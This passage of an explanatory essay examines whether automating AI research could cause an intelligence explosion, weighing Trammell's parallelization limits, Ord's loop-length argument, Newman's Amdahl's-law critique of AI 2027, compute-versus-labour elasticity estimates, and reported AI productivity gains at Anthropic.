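Even when r is the same, the speed of an explosion depends on λ. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages Ho and Whitfill's figures to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Assuming full automation and no shortage of computing power or data, each doubling of software then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes more than ten times as fast after about 17 months. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.43, which have the same ratio, each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before, and the tenfold acceleration takes 37 months.

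Fixed computing power for experiments could prevent the acceleration. Ho and Whitfill put labour's share of research at about a third, based on OpenAI's spending. If computing power is held constant, every estimate of r falls to about a third of its value, which puts them all below 1. Their growth rates for OpenAI's computing spending, staff and software efficiency from 2022 to 2025 imply an r of about 0.95 even before this reduction. However, these figures leave out research done elsewhere that OpenAI learned from.

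### Trammell's objection

Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that the rule is wrong for very large populations, whatever the value of λ. The rule implies that enough researchers can produce any pace of progress as long as λ is above zero. For example, with λ = 0.6 and no other bottleneck, ten billion times as many researchers would make progress a million times as fast.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, uses a robot factory to show why adding researchers is unlikely to speed up research without limit. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once,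 but someone would have to develop it first. Ho and Whitfill make the same point about AI research, where scientists must wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

The objection matters because takeoff models apply λ to enormous increases in research labour. In the median run of Davidson and Houlden's model, labour doubles 26 times in the first year, growing about 67 million-fold on top of the initial 900-fold increase. Some of that growth represents better or faster thinking, which the model converts into an equivalent number of copies, but it uses the same exponent throughout. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few percent a year.

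Trammell adds what he calls parallelization technology, which is anything that helps researchers divide work, do the parts at the same time, coordinate, and combine the results. Examples include the factory's simulator and the tools Anthropic built for running teams of agents. Useful research input then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

An earlier version of Trammell's idea, which Ho and Whitfill describe, lets the quality of software determine how many researchers can be useful. A simple formula of this kind is

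useful input = 2 ÷ (1/R + 1/S),

where both R and S start at 1. A thousand times as many researchers raise the useful input to 1.998, and no number can raise it to 2. This is the same as Amdahl's law when half the work can be divided. But the ceiling isn't permanent. If software quality doubles, the ceiling doubles to 4.

What happens after full automation therefore depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell describes three cases:

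| Parallelization technology improves | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | An explosion, as in the standard model |
| More slowly than research inputs, but faster than the technological frontier | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Possibly faster growth, but no endless acceleration |

Past growth rates can't show which case applies to AI. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers, rather than of ways to use them, has usually limited progress, so history contains little information about the ceiling. Estimates of r can still help rule out an explosion. If software quality has grown more slowly than research input, automated research on a fixed stock of chips won't explode in Trammell's model either. If it has grown faster, an explosion also requires the ceiling to rise quickly enough.

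In Davidson and Houlden's median run, the first year of full automation brings a little over three years of overall progress. If the company could never use more labour than it had on the first day, each doubling of software would take longer than the last, and that year would bring about 1.3 years of progress. This is an extreme case, since Trammell expects the ceiling on usable labour to rise.

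### How well AI researchers could work together

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't use an unlimited number of researchers. Training runs and experiments contain steps that must happen in order, and researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they produce.

Trying every possibility at once wouldn't avoid these problems. Even if each of a model's ten trillion weights could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Trammell calculates that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a storage system large enough to hold them all.

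AI systems may coordinate much better than people. A new copy can start with the same weights and context as an experienced one, so it doesn't need years of training. Copies can also share code, experiment logs and other results in a form that each can use immediately. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together when AI systems replace human researchers. After that, raising the number is itself a research problem.

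Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI takes about as much computation to run as current systems. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens OpenAI can generate in a day by the 50,000 to 5 million tokens that a day of human research might require. With p = 0.3, 200 million researchers would make progress four times as fast as 2 million. If existing tools could coordinate only 2 million, the other 198 million would add nothing until the tools improved.

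One weakness of current AI teams is that their members think alike. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as capable as Einstein, the copies would have the same biases. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. But developers can alter an AI system far more easily than a brain, so Trammell expects further training to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

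AI could also speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of workers. Each copy could become better at choosing which experiments to run, an ability some forecasters call research taste. AI researchers presumably won't leave to start rival companies, as people do. Trammell's ceiling doesn't directly limit either gain.

### Replies and a related argument

Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, largely accept Trammell's objection. They cite his paper when they warn that their growth model may fail for extremely large amounts of research labour. They agree that infinite labour could not produce infinite progress, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. They still conclude that an explosion is possible. The objection doesn't refute that conclusion, because compressing years of progress into months requires a large but finite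 acceleration.

Trammell doesn't claim that the limits will prevent an explosion, or that they will necessarily delay one. He also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper on how AI may speed up AI research. Two of the other co-authors work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) reports that the most uncertain link in the feedback loop is how much the discovery of better algorithms would speed up as models become more capable. The two METR researchers don't find any of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming, and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

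Ord finds a different problem with the same growth models. Their equations treat improvement as continuous, so every small gain immediately speeds up the next one. In reality, a company has to complete a loop of developing an improvement, building it into an AI system and putting the system to work. If the first loop took two years and each later one took half as long as the last, the company could complete infinitely many loops within four years. But if no loop could take less than a week, it could complete at most 52 a year. Software quality then couldn't become infinite in finite time, however large the gain from each loop.

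Ord's limit comes from the length of the loop, so it applies even if unlimited numbers of researchers can work together perfectly. It still allows very fast progress, since fifty-two successive improvements of 10% in one year would multiply software quality by 142. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite.

### Measuring the effect of more researchers

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed amount of time to work on the same research problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Because every group starts from the same program, the test would separate the effect of adding agents from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. It would also show the group size at which extra agents begin mostly to repeat work or slow one another down. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would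 show how much those tools change that size.

Such a test could also measure λ. If each tenfold increase in agents made progress four times as fast, λ would be 0.6 over the range tested. If the gain shrank with each increase, the standard rule would fail in the way Trammell expects. Tan and colleagues' experiment on a similar task used at most four agents. A useful test would need hundreds or thousands. Each group would also need enough computing power to run its experiments, because otherwise a shortage of chips could be mistaken for a failure of coordination.

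Trammell also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT training. If most of them work without the others, separate researchers could have found them at the same time. If many help only when combined with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order, so a larger population would have saved much less time.

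## Research steps that faster thinking does not shorten

Suppose a researcher spends a day designing an experiment and the chips take another day to run it. If the researcher thinks a hundred times faster, the design takes about 14 minutes, but the run still takes a day, so the whole project goes only about twice as fast. Forecasts of a rapid takeoff assume far larger gains. Whether they are right depends on how much of AI research consists of waiting for experiments to run, and on whether better researchers could avoid that waiting.

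### Newman's argument about AI 2027

AI 2027 first estimates how long each stage of progress would take human researchers with no help from AI and no extra chips, then estimates how much AI would speed up the work. The software engineer Steve Newman lists the median estimates in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. The last column below divides each stage's length by the speed-up at its start.

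| Stage | Years at human pace | Speed-up at the start | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 | 5 times | 8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 times | 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 | 250 times | 5 months |

By this simple calculation, well over a century of research takes less than two years. In the forecast, the speed-up is 2,000 times at the end of the last stage.

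Newman objected that such speed-ups are possible only if AI accelerates almost every part of the work. Besides designing and running experiments, AI companies collect and clean data, write evaluations, manage training runs and test models for safety, and some of these jobs will be harder to automate than others. Suppose the work consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of it, and AI helps enormously with 150, moderately with 40 and hardly at all with ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so by Amdahl's law progress can be at most 100 times as fast. For a 2,000-fold speed-up, they would have to make up less than 0.05%.

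AI 2027 anticipates this objection and describes an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but poor at carrying them out. If carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, Amdahl's formula limits the gain to a factor of two. But the formula assumes a fixed amount of work, and choosing better experiments reduces that amount. If researchers learn three times as much from each experiment, the company needs only a third as many, and progress can more than double.

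Newman replied that this works when progress is the product of two factors, the number of experiments and their quality, but that AI research has many more parts, and choosing better experiments can't make up for every weakness. Newman also expected AI to become good at carrying out experiments well before it became good at choosing them. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, doubted that the gap would be large, because long coding projects also involve vague goals and results that are hard to check.

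### What counts as an AI researcher

Part of the disagreement arose because Newman took "superhuman AI researcher" to mean a system that excels at what people with that job title do. Lifland explained that the authors meant nearly everything that researchers and engineers at an AI company do to make AI better at AI research, though they treated data collection separately.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out that a system meeting the broader definition is at least as good as people at whatever task would otherwise hold up the work, and about 30 times as fast. Even if it is only as good as people at Newman's ten difficult activities, it does them in a thirtieth of the time, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000.

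Greenblatt used mathematics as a test case, assuming it needs no experiments. A billion copies of each of the world's 1,000 best mathematicians, running 1,000 times as fast, should make progress more than 1,000 times as fast, because the copies can do everything the originals could. AI research differs because it needs chips for experiments. Greenblatt thinks a convincing argument against large speed-ups must show that a shortage of chips would prevent them.

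Newman accepted the point about definitions and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But a system that can do everything may take longer to build than one that can do a researcher's core tasks, and people would have to build it without its help. Newman still found the largest speed-ups hard to believe, because even a very small obstacle matters at 2,000 times the normal pace.

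The original argument still applies to AI that can do most research tasks but not all of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this stage by treating tasks as complements, so plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. In the model, better technology makes AI researchers cheaper to run and also shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. With only the first effect, the human tasks would eventually limit the pace of research. The paper deliberately leaves any shortage of chips for experiments out of the model.

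### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland address that shortage by comparing three imaginary companies with the same total computing power but very different workforces. The last row of the table follows from their figures.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
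| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company that has hired quickly | All among the world's best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| H100s per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. For each year of thinking, they get only as much computation from the company's ten million H100s as human researchers would get from 200,000.

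Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. If having fewer, slower and worse researchers reduces progress that much, having more, faster and better ones should increase it by a similar factor. Greenblatt therefore expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times, well above the median of eight that Davidson and Houlden chose for the initial speed-up. By the same argument, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little from automation.

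The comparison isn't perfectly symmetrical, and Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why:

- Extra workers help less as a team grows. To allow for this, SlowCorp has only five times fewer staff than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times more. The two steps then have about the same effect if the exponent λ is 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second.
- A week is an awkwardly short time for people to start and finish anything, so SlowCorp may do worse than its total hours of work suggest.
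- The best few researchers may matter much more than the typical one. SlowCorp loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp mostly improves its average.
- Companies may already have a sensible balance of staff and chips. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the wheat, but one with a hundred times as much water gains little.

Greenblatt answers the farming example by arguing that the balance has already changed enormously. The computing power used in AI research grew by a factor of more than ten million between 2012 and 2025, and it kept being useful. A commenter on the essay replied that computing power is the wrong measure, because researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Those models grew too, so the number of such experiments a company could run hardly changed.

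The comparison also has a more general problem. Companies developed today's AI research methods with thousands of chips per researcher, not hundreds of thousands. SlowCorp would do badly partly because nobody has worked out how to do research with its mix of staff and chips. AutomatedCorp's mix would be equally unfamiliar, but it would have 50 years of thinking time to adapt.

### How many experiments each researcher gets

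A fixed set of chips runs the same number of experiments however fast the researchers think. If each experiment takes 1,000 H100s for a day, ten million H100s used only for experiments complete 10,000 a day. That is two or three a day for each NormalCorp researcher, but only one every 20 days for each AutomatedCorp researcher, and 20 days is almost three years to a mind running 50 times as fast.

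If experiments were a thousandth of that size, each AutomatedCorp researcher could run 50 per calendar day, or one for each day's worth of thinking. The benefit depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Greenblatt finds it implausible that their results would quickly stop applying at larger sizes. If they did, the company could aim to build a smaller model instead. Greenblatt estimates that training with about a thousandth of the available computation would set the company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress. This would still be worthwhile if research at the smaller size went many times faster.

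The commenter doubted that small experiments could have led to some of the most important recent advances. Models the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, may be too weak to learn to use tools or reason at length. If so, no number of experiments on them would have shown that these methods work.

Some evidence supports this doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gundlach and colleagues on the early training of language models, which found that better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of 2.5 a year for frontier models but only 1.5 a year for small ones. Many of the improvements therefore seem to help mainly at large scale. But companies may have found these improvements because they were building ever larger models and had no reason to look for other kinds.

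Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment, reported in April 2026, in which a team of Claude agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. Their solution worked at small scale but did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

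### Can thinking replace computing power?

Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, the elasticity is the percentage by which companies increase computing power per researcher. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough of either can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements. If both inputs matter equally at the start, a standard formula is

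research effort = (½ × computeᑫ + ½ × labourᑫ)^(1/q), where q = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity.

At an elasticity of exactly 1, research effort is the square root of compute times labour. The table shows how much research effort rises if labour grows while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 | None |
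| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power. The estimate was 2.58 when they measured computing power directly, and −0.10 when they measured it by the number of experiments the size of a frontier model that it could run. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

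Companies' past spending supports opposite conclusions about whether computing and researchers' work can replace each other, depending on how the price of computing is measured. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing as it became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, which suggests that it can replace researchers' work. But frontier models grew faster than computing prices fell, so each frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to a salary. That companies still spent a growing share on computing suggests that researchers' work cannot replace these experiments.

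Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they didn't know how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed, which makes the second estimate especially doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

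The higher estimate, 2.58, also depends on the data used and how computing prices are calculated. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated computing prices differently. They describe their checks as giving similar results throughout, but an elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling, unlike their original estimate.

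If the elasticity is below 1, Whitfill and Wu think an explosion on a fixed stock of chips is unlikely. It would require each improvement to make the next so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could have started one. A smaller acceleration could still be large, since the ceiling for an elasticity of 0.8 is 16 times the original research effort. Better researchers might also raise the ceiling by learning more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu's model holds constant how far researchers can shrink an experiment and still trust the result.

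Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Randomly giving teams different amounts of each would provide better evidence but would cost much more.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives more weight to the shortage of experiments than AI 2027 did. It moves the same team's median date for fully automated coding three to five years later, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before that point. In the new model, better coding helps less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments, and progress then depends mainly on research taste, or skill in choosing experiments. Greenblatt had argued that taste could make the same chips more than 100 times as useful. If the best employee uses computing power ten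 times as well as the median one, an AI ahead of the best employee by twice that gap on a logarithmic scale would use it 100 times as well as the best employee. Nobody has tested whether taste can improve that far.

The new model's results range from a takeoff lasting a few months to one that stalls until the company gets more chips. Lifland estimates a 30% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three years.

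### Steps outside the computer

Research outside AI often has to wait for things that faster chips can't speed up. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, from Epoch AI, notes that much research may need technical equipment and laboratory facilities as well as researchers. AI research ultimately depends on physical work too. *AI 2027* concentrates on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to produce in quantity. Making an advanced chip typically takes about three months in the factory, because each wafer goes through hundreds of steps in order.

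A commenter on Newman's essay listed other physical jobs in AI research. Technicians have to lay cables, test power supplies and replace parts that fail during training. Companies have to find sites with enough electricity, and some equipment takes years to arrive.

Living things set their own pace. Human cells in a laboratory typically divide about once a day, so growing one cell into a million takes 20 divisions, or about 20 days. Suppose a biologist wants to know what a gene does and edits it in human cells. One round of the work might go as follows:

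| Step | Human researcher | Researcher 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Design the experiment | 5 days | 1.2 hours |
| Wait for DNA from a supplier | 5 days | 5 days |
| Edit a cell and grow it into a million | 20 days | 20 days |
| Treat the cells and take measurements | 5 days | 5 days |
| Interpret the results | 5 days | 1.2 hours |
| Total | 40 days | About 30 days |

If the project needs ten rounds, each based on the last, it takes the human 400 days and the fast researcher about 300, so faster thinking speeds up the project by only about a third. A hundred laboratories could test a hundred genes in each round, but each round would still take 30 days.

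The fast researcher gains more by changing the plan. If careful thought reduces the ten rounds to three, the project takes about 90 days and runs more than four times as fast. If the researcher can use bacteria to answer the question, growth takes less than seven hours, because bacteria can divide every 20 minutes. A round then takes 10 to 11 days. Yudkowsky's protein example relies on finding such a shortcut.

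Some studies measure what happens over a set period, which faster thinking does not shorten. To learn whether a drug keeps patients alive for five years, doctors have to follow them for five years. Researchers can get an answer sooner from an earlier sign, such as whether a tumour shrinks, but they first have to show that this sign predicts survival, and that may take long trials too.

A commenter defended fast progress by comparing human engineering with evolution. People built aircraft by ignoring every method that takes a million years, though someone used to evolution's pace might have said that nothing much heavier than the largest bird could learn to fly in less time than that. An AI might likewise look only for methods that give results quickly. Newman replied that rapid tests on small models might improve some parts of AI but leave other important parts unchanged.

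### How much AI has sped up research so far

The largest reported gains are in coding. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, and the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code and not its value.

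Even a true eightfold speedup in coding would speed up research much less. If coding takes half of a project's time and the other work takes as long as before, the project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic also expects human code review to become a bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

Claude has improved even more on a test in which it makes a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. This work is much easier to automate than deciding what to study, because the test has a fixed goal and gives a quick, exact result.

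Anthropic has weaker evidence that Claude is getting better at such decisions. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had made a wrong decision, then asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. It preferred the choice of the best November 2025 model to the researcher's 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when researchers had gone wrong, the figures show improvement between models but not that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

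Estimates of overall productivity are lower than the coding figures. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, though the company thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. Technical workers in a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People may misjudge such gains. A team that produces four times as much also doesn't necessarily make AI improve four times as fast, especially if it has to wait for chips to run its experiments.

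Cunningham and colleagues used the Anthropic figure to ask whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Past data suggest that algorithms have improved about as fast as research effort has grown, and that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the index by about 0.065 points. For the feedback to sustain itself, each extra point on the index must then raise research productivity by at least

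1 ÷ 6.5 = 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

The 9% is probably too high, because it relies on the staff's own estimate without correcting it and assumes that a gain in people's output produces an equal gain in research. It is also an average, and the benefit of each point appears to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that progress had not become self-sustaining over that period, but they don't rule out that it soon could.
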